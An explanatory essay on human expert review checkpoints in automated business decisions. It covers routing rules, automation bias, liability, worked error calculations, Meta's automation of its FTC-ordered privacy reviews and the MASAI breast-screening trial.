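# Expert review checkpoints in company AI decisions: how they work, whether they reduce errors, and whether they protect firms from liability

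## What an expert checkpoint is and why companies add one

An expert checkpoint is a fixed point in an automated decision process where a qualified person must review a case before the decision takes effect. Companies add checkpoints where software makes or proposes decisions that the law regulates, such as insurance denials, loans, hiring, account closures, court filings and readings of medical scans.

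A hypothetical home-insurance claim shows how a checkpoint usually works. A policyholder reports water damage and uploads photographs and a plumber's invoice. Software compares them with the policy, classifies the damage as the result of a months-long leak, and proposes refusing payment because the policy covers only sudden damage. Under the insurer's routing rule, which determines which cases go to an expert, the system pays small claims by itself but sends every proposed refusal to a licensed claims adjuster. The adjuster reviews the file and can approve, change or reject the refusal before the insurer sends its letter. The adjuster might notice that the invoice describes a joint that burst the same week, but might miss this detail if many other cases are waiting.

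In this example, the insurer is the deployer, meaning the company that uses the software in its decisions, and the software's supplier is the vendor. The adjuster is a human in the loop, meaning a person who acts on each decision. The design is called expert-in-the-loop if that person has relevant professional knowledge or a licence. If refusals went out automatically and a supervisor watched the weekly totals and stepped in on exceptions, the supervisor would be a human on the loop. If nobody reviewed or watched the decisions, they would be fully automated.

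The law-review article *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses the example of a job-screening system that scans résumés for certain terms and video interviews for personality traits, then rejects candidates who fall short. Humans are "off" the loop if no one oversees the system, and a human is in the loop if someone can change or approve an individual rejection. The definition deliberately includes no test of quality. A reviewer who approves outputs without examining the case still counts, because the laws it covers often put people into a process without making sure they could do the job.

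The kind of expert a firm needs depends on the purpose of the review. Orrie Dinstein, chief privacy officer of the insurance-broking group Marsh McLennan, and a colleague, Jaymin Kim, advise firms to settle that purpose before choosing a reviewer. Their article was published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A reviewer checking for accuracy has to know the subject matter, one checking for transparency has to know how the AI works, and one checking for legal compliance has to know the rules on automated decisions. The adjuster may be an expert on policies and pipes but not know why the software misreads photographs.

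### What sellers promise and what compliance specialists doubt

Sellers of AI systems and compliance software claim that human review reduces errors, makes decisions transparent, and protects the company legally.

The software developer TechAhead tells prospective customers that organisations with a human in the loop report 40% productivity gains and fewer AI errors. Pearl, which sells AI with verification by licensed experts, says in *Don't Wipe Out on the AI Acceleration Wave* (2025) that this verification ensures accuracy and accountability. It also offers regulated industries workflows in which "no automated decision is opaque". In *Why Human-Guided AI Wins in Regulated and High-Risk Workflows*, a marketing article for the AI company Turing, Hildabrant says structured human oversight keeps decisions explainable and auditable in tasks such as claims processing.

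The legal promise tends to be vaguer. Pearl uses the phrase "Legal Resilience" and elsewhere recommends human-reviewed AI to firms that need "audit defensibility". Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance products to banks, describes programmes in which experts remain responsible for approval, and says this makes a compliance chief more confident with regulators. None of these companies says which legal claim a checkpoint would defeat or which rule it would satisfy.

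Some of the support for expert checkpoints comes from outside the industry. WashU Law's *Navigating AI compliance*, a university page, lists human-in-the-loop requirements among the mechanisms needed to address errors and non-compliance. In *The missing layer of AI governance is the human one*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Wang (2026) reports from interviews that the organisations which scale AI with confidence have built a disciplined practice of human judgement around every automated decision. This is hard to reconcile with Pearl's acknowledgement that a company loses the efficiency gain if an expert has to review every output. Companies use routing rules to avoid that loss, so most checkpoints cover only some cases.

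In 2026, compliance specialists and regulators began to question the practice openly. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, thought it more important for firms to retain overall accountability. Hodge (2026), writing in the compliance trade press, asked in *Don't overestimate the value of 'human in the loop' for AI governance* which human should have the job and whether it should be just one person. Gurtu (2026), who heads an AI company and so has a commercial interest, argued in *'Human-in-the-Loop' is the industry's most comfortable lie* that in most deployments the phrase is closer to marketing than to engineering. Gurtu says a real human in the loop needs approval gates before consequential actions, a record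 detailed enough to reconstruct the system's reasons, and the practical ability to interrupt an action in progress.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), published at the end of November, raised the most concrete doubt about expert checkpoints. It cites a randomised study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. As the researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Just one physician in eight mentioned the decline unprompted, and even in reply to a direct question, no more than 37.5% reported it. One group had to classify each recording first and saw the AI's classification only afterwards, a common recommendation for keeping reviewers independent. In the final block, that group scored 52%, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

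Every AI answer in the final block was wrong, so a physician could be right only by disagreeing with the AI. The physicians' 58% accuracy therefore means that they corrected 58% of its errors. That is useful, but a company that told a regulator its doctors would catch the AI's errors would be wrong about four times in ten. Neely acknowledges the study's limits: it tested a single diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly.

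*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) offers one explanation for results like these. Spatola, a social psychologist writing about government agencies, found in earlier experiments that people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and that this reliance made them worse at noticing even obvious mistakes. If the same happens in companies, a checkpoint may work in its first month and then become less effective, because the software's good record makes reviewers less vigilant.

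### Where the criticism began

Much of this repeats an argument about how governments use algorithms. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful" without defining the word precisely.

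Green then compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms, and found little support for any of them. People often show automation bias, meaning they accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct at three times the true rate. People who overrule the machine often do so badly. Judges in several American jurisdictions overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. But Green also cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

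Green was more worried that relying on such review anyway gives a false sense of security, makes flawed algorithms look acceptable, and lets agencies and vendors shift accountability to the lowest-level operator. Green proposes that agencies show evidence that their planned oversight works, and win public approval, before adopting an algorithm. The survey covered public bodies, but Green notes that much of the analysis applies outside government.

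### How law puts people in the loop

Firms have reasons to add a reviewer even if the reviewer catches few errors, and Crootof and colleagues trace many of those reasons to law. Colorado, for example, requires "meaningful human review" when its government agencies use facial recognition for decisions with legal effects, and defines that as review by trained people with authority to change the decision. Older laws can also require a person unintentionally. Only certain professionals may write prescriptions, so software that recommends a drug needs one of them to prescribe it.

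More often the law encourages a human presence without requiring one, and the article identifies three ways in which it does so.

Adding a reviewer can let a company avoid stricter rules. European data-protection law places extra duties on companies that make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement ("solely automated" decisions), which gives them a motive to involve a person. American law gives makers of clinical software a similar motive by exempting some products that leave the decision to a health professional.

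A reviewer can also absorb liability. If a physician accepts an algorithm's wrong diagnosis, the physician is more likely to be liable than the developer, although the law is unsettled. The developer therefore has an incentive to leave the final decision to a doctor. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". IDx-DR is one of the few systems that diagnose without a doctor, and its developer carries malpractice insurance because there is no doctor to absorb the liability. Crootof and colleagues point out that the incentive is just as strong when the human has no effective means of changing the outcome.

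Finally, a human reviewer can make a decision harder to challenge on procedural grounds. Teachers in Houston brought such a challenge, successfully arguing that their school district had denied them due process by rating them with an algorithm whose workings they could not inspect. The incentive to add a reviewer is strongest for government bodies, because the constitutional guarantee of due process binds them and not private companies. A private firm has this incentive only where a statute, contract or regulator requires a fair process.

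The law can also discourage companies from adding human review. YouTube reportedly automates copyright takedowns partly because using a human reviewer would raise the legal expectation of a careful, expensive analysis of fair use.

### The "best of both worlds" assumption

Lawmakers and companies tend to justify adding a human by arguing that machines are fast and consistent, people understand context, and the combination should have both strengths. Crootof and colleagues call this the MABA-MABA trap, after lists of what "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At" that go back to a 1951 study of air traffic control. They accept that the lists contain some truth, but they object that joining a person to a machine creates a new system with its own failures, which nobody can predict by inspecting either part.

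In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators relying on misleading instruments took steps that uncovered the reactor core. The instruments showed a valve as closed when it was open, and none showed whether water still covered the core. Better operators reading the same panel might well have done the same. The adjuster in the water-damage case faces a smaller version of this problem if the screen displays the software's summary but the plumber's invoice is three clicks away.

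The article recommends deciding what job the reviewer should do, because nobody can judge whether a reviewer succeeds at an unstated job. It lists nine possible roles, and one person can fill several at once.

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, adjust for unusual circumstances, counter bias |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails |
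| Justificatory | Give reasons that the affected person can accept or contest |
| Dignitary | Show respect by having a human decide about a human |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that the organisation has done something |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users |

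Michigan's unemployment agency provides an example of the corrective role. It used a system named MIDAS to find benefit fraud. Without human involvement, MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, and then began to seize wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. The error rate was 44% when a human reviewer took part. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding. The lower error rate favours human review, but the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the others, and with 44% of findings still wrong, review did not correct much.

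One role of an expert reviewer is to be accountable for the decision, as when clinical software presents information and leaves the final decision to a physician. Crootof and colleagues think it fair to hold that physician responsible, provided he or she has the power, information, judgement and time to decide, while a physician without these merely takes the blame.

An expert plays a "warm body" role when a checkpoint exists to keep people employed. The American Medical Association's preference for the term "augmented intelligence" has been cited as an example, because the term stresses that AI assists doctors and does not replace them. Such a checkpoint can keep doctors employed and still harm patients if the doctors' interventions make the results worse.

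### Three meanings of "protection"

A company that adds a checkpoint for legal protection wants to reduce its compliance liability, meaning its exposure to fines, orders, damages or sanctions for breaking a legal duty, including a contractual one. The three incentives that Crootof and colleagues describe suggest three different benefits, although a phrase such as "Legal Resilience" makes them sound like one. A checkpoint can provide one of these benefits without the others.

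A company may add an expert checkpoint to avoid a rule altogether, arguing that a law on automated decisions or medical devices does not apply because a person takes part. Whether this works depends on the law's wording and how much human involvement it requires. Even if the argument succeeds, all other laws still apply, so an insurer whose refusals count as human decisions must still honour its policies.

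A checkpoint can also help a company defend itself against a claim. If a rule applies and someone alleges that the company broke it, the company can offer the review as evidence that it acted with care or followed the required process. Whether this defense works depends on what the reviewers actually did. The checkpoint's records can help the company's opponent as easily as the company, for instance if they show that an adjuster approved hundreds of refusals and rejected none.

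The last reason is to move blame to the reviewer. After an error, the company or its vendor points to the professional who signed. This does nothing for the injured customer, and it gives the reviewer a reason to refuse the job or charge more for it. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues for the opposite rule, which would shift liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it. Existing law already limits blame-shifting, because an employer generally has to answer for mistakes its employees make in the course of their work. An insurer therefore gains little by blaming its own adjuster. A vendor that leaves the final decision to a customer's staff, or a company that hires an outside professional to sign, has more room to try to shift the blame.

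## How a checkpoint is built into a workflow, with Meta's product risk reviews as an example

Before its adjuster opens a file, the insurer in the water-damage example must decide which claims the adjuster will see, at what stage, with what information and with how much authority. Depending on these choices, two insurers that both truthfully advertise human review could get very different results, with one correcting most of its software's errors and the other almost none.

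### Which cases go to an expert

A routing rule can select cases for human review by their stakes, their legal category, the software's confidence, or chance. Routing by stakes sends every claim above, say, $10,000 to a reviewer. Routing by legal category sends every decision of a type the law treats specially, such as a refusal, whatever the amount. Both rules are easy to explain to a regulator. But large claims aren't necessarily the ones the software gets wrong, so reviewers may spend most of their day confirming correct decisions.

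Confidence routing is meant to send reviewers the decisions most likely to be wrong. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, analyse a version with two thresholds. The insurer's software might score each claim from 0 to 1 for how likely the policy is to exclude the damage. The insurer would automatically pay claims that score below 0.2, automatically refuse those above 0.9, and send the rest to an adjuster. Widening the middle band takes more reviewer time, and in Muric and Minton's simulations, more review added very little accuracy beyond some point.

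This rule misses errors that the software makes with high confidence. Software that mistakes a burst joint for a slow leak may give the claim a score of 0.97, and nobody would review it. The insurer can guard against that by sending every refusal to an adjuster regardless of score. It should also send a random sample of the cases that no other rule selects. Random sampling is a poor way to find individual errors, but without it the insurer has little except complaints and appeals from which to estimate how many errors its other rules miss.

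### What the expert sees, and when

The natural place for a checkpoint is just before the decision takes effect, which works for software that makes a single classification. But an AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps, may read the file, look up the policy, write to the plumber and draft the refusal before anyone checks its work. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced what went wrong in 95 failed runs of such agents. The error typically occurred about 18% of the way through a run, and the failure typically became visible another two-thirds of the run later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

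An expert who sees only the finished letter is unlikely to notice such an error, so the finding supports adding an extra check soon after the agent has settled the basic facts, such as when the joint burst. This evidence is only suggestive, because a language model did the tracing and most of the tasks were general research questions unrelated to insurance or lending.

During the review, the expert needs the source documents beside the software's proposal. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) lists incomplete outputs and badly designed screens among the ways human review fails. Telling the expert why the case was sent for review also helps. An adjuster who knows that the software was unsure about a claim will probably read it more closely than one who thinks it is routine.

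A harder question is whether the expert should judge the case before seeing the software's answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a statistical argument for independent judgement that is about software security but transfers easily. Suppose the insurer's software is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer misses 30% of errors. If the two fail independently, 1.5% of all decisions are errors that the reviewer misses. But suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard. On easy cases the software errs 1% of the time and the reviewer misses 10% of errors, and on hard ones the figures are 9% and 50%. The averages are still 5% and 30%, but missed errors now make up 2.3% of decisions, about 50% more than before. Ghanem adds that a person who reads the software's answer before forming a view is no longer independent of it, which would raise the figure further.

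The heart-sound experiment that Neely cites is some evidence against this argument, since judging first did not make the physicians better at resisting the AI's errors. Independent judgement also takes more work, because the adjuster has to assess the whole claim without the software's output. A compromise that takes less work is to hide the output in a small share of cases and use the disagreements to measure how much the software sways reviewers in the rest.

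### What the expert can do

A firm can find out how long a review should take by timing a few experts who work without the software. Six minutes may be enough to review some photographs and a plumber's invoice, but hardly enough for a disputed medical history. Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna reportedly spent an average of only 1.2 seconds on each denial.

Reviewers also need authority. Chiodo and colleagues draw on earlier research that sets four conditions for effective oversight: reviewers understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight. A formal right to reject does not give reviewers the power to intervene if approving takes one click while rejecting takes a written justification and a supervisor's consent. Requiring only a short reason for either decision would remove that imbalance.

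The adjuster needs someone to pass cases to when they are beyond the adjuster's expertise, such as an engineer for a question about pipes or a lawyer for a question about coverage. The firm must also decide what happens if nobody answers in time. If unreviewed refusals go out automatically after 48 hours, the process becomes fully automated again whenever the queue is long. If the insurer instead pays unreviewed claims after 48 hours, it bears the cost of its own delay and has a reason to hire enough adjusters.

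### What the log records

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain that runs from the source data through the software's recommendation and the decision to its effects. For the water-damage claim, a useful log would hold:

- the photographs and invoice as the insurer received them
- the version of the software, its score and its proposed refusal
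- the routing rule that selected the claim
- the adjuster's identity and licence, and what the screen displayed
- the times at which the adjuster opened and closed the file
- the adjuster's decision and reason, and any earlier view formed before seeing the output
- the letter that went out, and the result of any appeal

Firms can easily leave the appeal out of the log, because a different department usually handles it, but it is the entry most likely to show whether the decision was right. A log that ends at "approved by adjuster" is evidence of little more than that somebody was present.

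### A formal classification of setups

Whether a reviewer can affect the outcome depends partly on how the process is structured. Chiodo and colleagues try to make this precise using the oracle machine, an idea from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what computers can calculate in principle. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question, and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is a person. A question counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. The power to stop the process altogether is not enough to make a question real.

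This gives three types of setup, which the paper illustrates with a car's route planner. In trivial monitoring, the user answers no real questions, as when the driver sees one route and can only accept or refuse it. In an endpoint action, the user answers exactly one real question and the program then finishes, as when the driver picks from several routes. In an involved interaction, the user answers more than one real question, possibly with no limit fixed beforehand, as when the driver and planner go back and forth about when to leave, where to stop and what to avoid.

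This classification is separate from the usual distinction between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. An adjuster who must sign every refusal is in the loop, but the setup is still trivial monitoring if the adjuster's only alternative is to hold the letter back and leave the claim unresolved. It becomes an endpoint action if the adjuster can replace the refusal with a payment. It becomes an involved interaction if the software prompts the adjuster for the date on the invoice, recalculates, and then prompts them to indicate whether the photographs show old staining.

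Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the most potential for safety, though they expect it to bring its own failures, such as fatigue and long exchanges that barely change the result. They also acknowledge that the types are hard to tell apart in practice. For example, twenty yes-or-no questions fixed in advance are mathematically equivalent to one choice from a list of about a million options, even though they look like an involved interaction. A company could also ask plenty of questions and ignore the answers, and somebody would have to inspect the program to find out.

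Chiodo and colleagues argue that the trade-off between explainability and responsibility is unavoidable. Every real question reveals something about what the software is doing at that point, so a long exchange breaks one opaque process into several smaller ones. But a longer exchange also makes it harder to tell whose contribution caused a bad result. If there is only a single approval at the end, the person who gave it is easy to identify.

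That seems too strong. Chiodo and colleagues argue for the trade-off in prose and do not derive it from their definitions. An insurer that logs every answer could rerun the software with one answer changed and see whether the refusal turns into a payment. Reruns are less informative when the software gives different results for the same input, as language models often do, but repeating them many times would still help. The single signature is also less clear than it seems, because it shows who signed, but the cause may still lie in the software or in the 72 seconds the signer had. Chiodo and colleagues themselves warn against making the signer a scapegoat.

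### How routing changes the number of errors

Suppose the insurer's software makes 10,000 decisions in a month and gets 500 of them wrong. The routing rule sends 2,000 cases to experts, including 300 of the wrong ones. The experts correct 70% of those 300, or 210. They also wrongly overturn 2% of the 1,700 correct decisions they see, which adds 34 new errors. The number of wrong decisions falls from 500 to 324. Of these, 200 never reached an expert, experts missed 90, and experts created the other 34.

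Reviewing every case may barely reduce errors if an insurer doesn't hire more experts. At six minutes a case, reviewing the 2,000 routed cases takes 200 hours, while reviewing all 10,000 would take 1,000. Without new hires, the experts would have only 72 seconds per case. If haste cuts their catch rate to 40% and they still wrongly overturn 2% of correct decisions, they fix 200 errors and create 190, which lowers the total from 500 to 490.

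| Design | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| 2,000 cases chosen at random, six minutes each | 70 | 38 | 468 | 200 |
| 2,000 cases chosen by the routing rule, six minutes each | 210 | 34 | 324 | 200 |
| All 10,000 cases, 72 seconds each | 200 | 190 | 490 | 200 |
| All 10,000 cases, six minutes each | 350 | 190 | 340 | 1,000 |

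Paying for the full 1,000 hours restores the 70% catch rate, but it costs five times as much as routing and leaves 16 more errors. This is because the 8,000 cases outside the routing rule contain only 200 errors. Experts would correct 140 of those but introduce errors into 156 of the 7,800 correct decisions.

Reviewing a group of cases reduces errors only if *p* × *c* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *f*, where *p* is the share of the group that the software got wrong, *c* is the catch rate, and *f* is the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. With a 70% catch rate and 2% false overturns, *p* has to exceed about 2.8%. In this example, *p* is 15% among the routed cases and 2.5% among the rest.

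The calculation counts every error equally, but some errors may matter more to the insurer or under the law. If a wrongful refusal does far more harm than a wrongful payment, reviewing every refusal can be worthwhile even when very few are wrong. Experts may also wrongly overturn decisions less often in easy cases than in hard ones, which would improve the figures for full review.

### Two systems with similar accuracy and different review needs

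The routing rule in the example is good because the fifth of cases it selects contains three-fifths of the errors. Real AI systems vary a lot in how well their stated confidence supports such a rule, as Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI showed in *READY or Not* (2026). They gave 16 systems 750 audit questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system read the record, chose one of four verdicts and stated its confidence as a percentage. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system and the other half to test it. Verdicts below the threshold went to a hypothetical reviewer.

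OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of the first batch of cases by itself, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. For the combination of software and reviewer to qualify at a target of 76% correct, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. The study computes the combined reliability as

share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts + share reviewed × success rate of review.

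The difference comes from the accuracy of the verdicts accepted without review. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide than GPT-5.4's to whether an answer was right. The study's results imply that about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed verdicts were right, compared with about 78% of GPT-5.4's.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would correctly settle 90% of the cases they received, without having clinicians review any. They then calculated how low that rate could fall before each model would no longer qualify. The minimum was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. Better routing therefore reduced the amount of review and made the result less dependent on the quality of the reviewers, which is arguably the more valuable benefit.

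The exact percentages depend on the target. Two other systems had identical accuracy, but the one with the better confidence signal needed more review (61.9% against 33.9%) because none of its available thresholds came close to the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values and could qualify only by sending every case to a reviewer. A buyer could not have learned any of this from a vendor's accuracy figure. A company also cannot keep its old threshold after switching to a new model, because a material change to the system calls for a new test.

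### How to tell whether review is real

Much depends on the assumed catch rate of 90%, which a firm cannot get from ordinary records because an error that everybody missed looks the same as a correct decision. To measure the rate, the firm has to plant errors in the queue without telling reviewers which cases they are, and remove them before they affect a customer. If adjusters correct 35 of 50 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 70%, although with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%.

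Seeded errors may also be much easier to spot than the software's own, for example if a clerk creates them by altering dates on correct files. To detect this, Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewers' miss rate on the software's real errors by their miss rate on independently seeded errors. A ratio of 1 means that the reviewers and the software fail independently, and a ratio of 2 means that reviewers miss the software's errors twice as often as the seeded ones. An insurer could estimate the first rate from old mistakes that appeals or audits uncovered.

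The override rate is easier to collect but has to be compared with the known error rate. In the worked example, 300 of the 2,000 cases the experts see (15%) are wrong, and the experts change 244 (12.2%). An override rate of 1% would show that the review was failing, since experts who changed only 20 cases could correct at most 20 of the 300 errors. A rate close to 15% would be weak evidence that the review was working, because a reviewer who changed 300 cases at random would correct only about 45 errors and create about 255.

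Review time can show that a review was too short to be genuine, but a long time may only mean that the adjuster left the file open. The spread of review times is more informative than the average, because a few long reviews can raise the average enough to hide hundreds that took seconds. Queue depth, the number of cases waiting, gives earlier warning that reviews may become rushed. One adjuster working eight hours at six minutes a case clears 80 cases a day. If 100 arrive each day, 400 cases are waiting after 20 working days, and the adjuster will be under pressure to speed up well before the catch rate drops.

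### Meta's privacy review and its automation

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, uses a checkpoint to review products instead of individual customers. Meta is legally required to do part of this review. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, had charged the company with violating an earlier privacy order. To settle the charges in 2020, Meta paid $5 billion and accepted new obligations.

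The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Meta to conduct a privacy review before it introduces a new or modified product, service or practice. The review must assess the risks to users' information, the safeguards against them, and whether users receive enough notice and, where necessary, give consent. For every product that goes ahead, Meta must record the safeguards and the outcome of the review, such as approval or conditional approval.

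The order sorts products by stakes and legal category, and requires a longer written statement for riskier ones, including completely new products, products for minors, and those that involve health, financial or biometric information. The statement must also list safeguards that the company considered and did not adopt, with reasons, which is more than most approval logs contain. Every quarter, the statements and a list of all privacy decisions go to the chief executive and an outside assessor. The assessor examines the whole programme every two years and may not rely primarily on management's word. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must certify compliance, which according to the FTC exposes him personally to civil and criminal penalties.

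The clause that mandates the review does not explicitly require a person to carry it out. Elsewhere, the order mentions "ongoing manual reviews and automated scans" as ways of monitoring outside app developers. It also requires Meta to adjust its programme in light of more efficient technology. Meta can therefore reasonably argue from the text that software may do much of the reviewing, provided that the review still assesses the risks and the records are accurate.

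For years, people did nearly all of Meta's product risk reviews, and a product could not launch until risk assessors had approved it. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR report based on internal documents, describes a plan to soon automate up to 90% of these reviews, including those covering risks to minors and the spread of harmful content. The product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" listing risks and requirements, then verify for itself that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team would usually decide whether to request a human review.

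Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that human experts still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed. According to the documents, however, Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and youth risk. Decisions about products and user data in the European Union would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters.

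IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach* quotes a fuller reply from Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said people had written rules in advance for decisions that needed no nuanced discussion, such as those about deleting data, and a system now applied the rules automatically. Anything the system flagged or the rules did not cover went to a person.

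The two accounts can be reconciled, because Sherman was describing the policy and NPR was describing the individual reviews. If people write a rule and software applies it to a thousand products, people have made the policy but haven't looked at most of the products. Products decided under the rules don't go through an expert checkpoint.

The weak point is probably the routing, which depends heavily on what the product team writes in the questionnaire. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how quickly they launch. A team that fails to notice a risk may not report it, and the case then never reaches an expert, like the 200 errors in the worked example. EPIC's *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* objects more broadly that assessing a product takes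 expertise from several disciplines and an understanding of who will use it. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy official, told NPR that automated flags could cut duplicated work, though she wanted people to check them. The worked example partly supports her view, since experts who no longer read thousands of harmless updates have more time for the dangerous ones.

In October 2025, however, Meta also cut staff in its risk organisation, rather than only moving that time to harder cases. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reported that Michel Protti, the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, explained the cuts by saying technology could now handle routine processes. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reported that Meta cut more than 100 people, and that their teams seemed to be the ones responsible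 for complying with the FTC settlement.

By March 2026 Meta was describing AI as the core of the programme. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) says the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. AI fills in documents beforehand, identifies the relevant legal requirements, scans product proposals for problems, and in most cases does "a first pass". Experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on novel and high-impact cases. Meta's stated goal is to make manual processes "the fallback" rather than the default.

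It is unclear whether experts double-check every review or only a sample. If Meta conducts 30,000 reviews a year and sends a tenth to people, experts never see the other 27,000. Protti says the new programme finds risks earlier and applies safeguards more consistently, which is plausible for software that reads code while engineers write it. But he does not say what share of risks it catches, how often experts override it, or how many reviews people still perform. In content moderation, a separate operation, Meta says new AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people, but staff quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) call the change a mess.

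Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the order's extensive records. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* describes an early report by the outside assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti. Protiviti concluded that Facebook had invested extensively in its privacy programme, but the public version of the report blacked out the name of the review process and even the number of documents Protiviti had examined. The FTC and the assessor can see far more than the people whose data the process protects.

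The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* reports that by late 2026 the company had dropped the most aggressive part of a wider plan to replace employees' work with AI agents, because the technology fell short of expectations. That plan concerned the workforce in general, so the change does not mean that Meta has restored human risk reviews.

Meta is also contesting who may supervise the settlement. In November 2026, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, its lawyer told a federal judge in Washington that his court, not the FTC, had exclusive jurisdiction over it. The outcome could directly affect the reviews because the FTC had earlier proposed to tighten the order. One change would restrict new or modified products until an outside assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied, according to FindKnowDo's *FTC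 Proposes Placing Tougher Restrictions on Facebook Collection of Data on Minors*. Meta could still let software conduct most individual reviews, but under the proposed change a failure in the programme as a whole could hold up every launch.

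## Breast-cancer screening: expert review that was tested in a randomised trial

Meta has not published a comparison of its old and new review processes, so outsiders cannot tell which catches more risks. Radiologists in southern Sweden ran such a comparison for breast-cancer screening, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI). They randomly selected which women would be screened using software that determined whether one or two radiologists read each woman's X-rays. The trial provides unusually strong evidence that experts working with AI can do better than experts alone.

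### How the trial used AI

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, because the second finds some cancers that the first misses. They either clear the woman or recall her for further tests, and they can send a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decide together. Double reading takes a lot of time, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

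In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software could also mark suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or higher, but the radiologists were told to read the image before turning the marks on. They were also told to recall women in the top 1% or so of risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Mammograms that the software failed to score went to ordinary double reading.

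Under this routing rule, unlike the insurer's, the software never settled a case by itself. A radiologist looked at every woman's images and made the decision, even when her score was the lowest.

The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, which goes against the common advice to keep reviewers independent of the machine. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that they wanted to use the software's influence on the radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer tumours when they knew it was likely.

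Between April 2021 and December 2022, the hospital's imaging system randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. Neither the women nor the staff who took the X-rays knew which group each woman was in, but the radiologists did. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read. The same 16 radiologists read images from both groups, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the results.

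### More cancers found with fewer readings

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening, the false alarms and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results.

| Result | AI-supported reading (53,043 women) | Standard double reading (52,872 women) |
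|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
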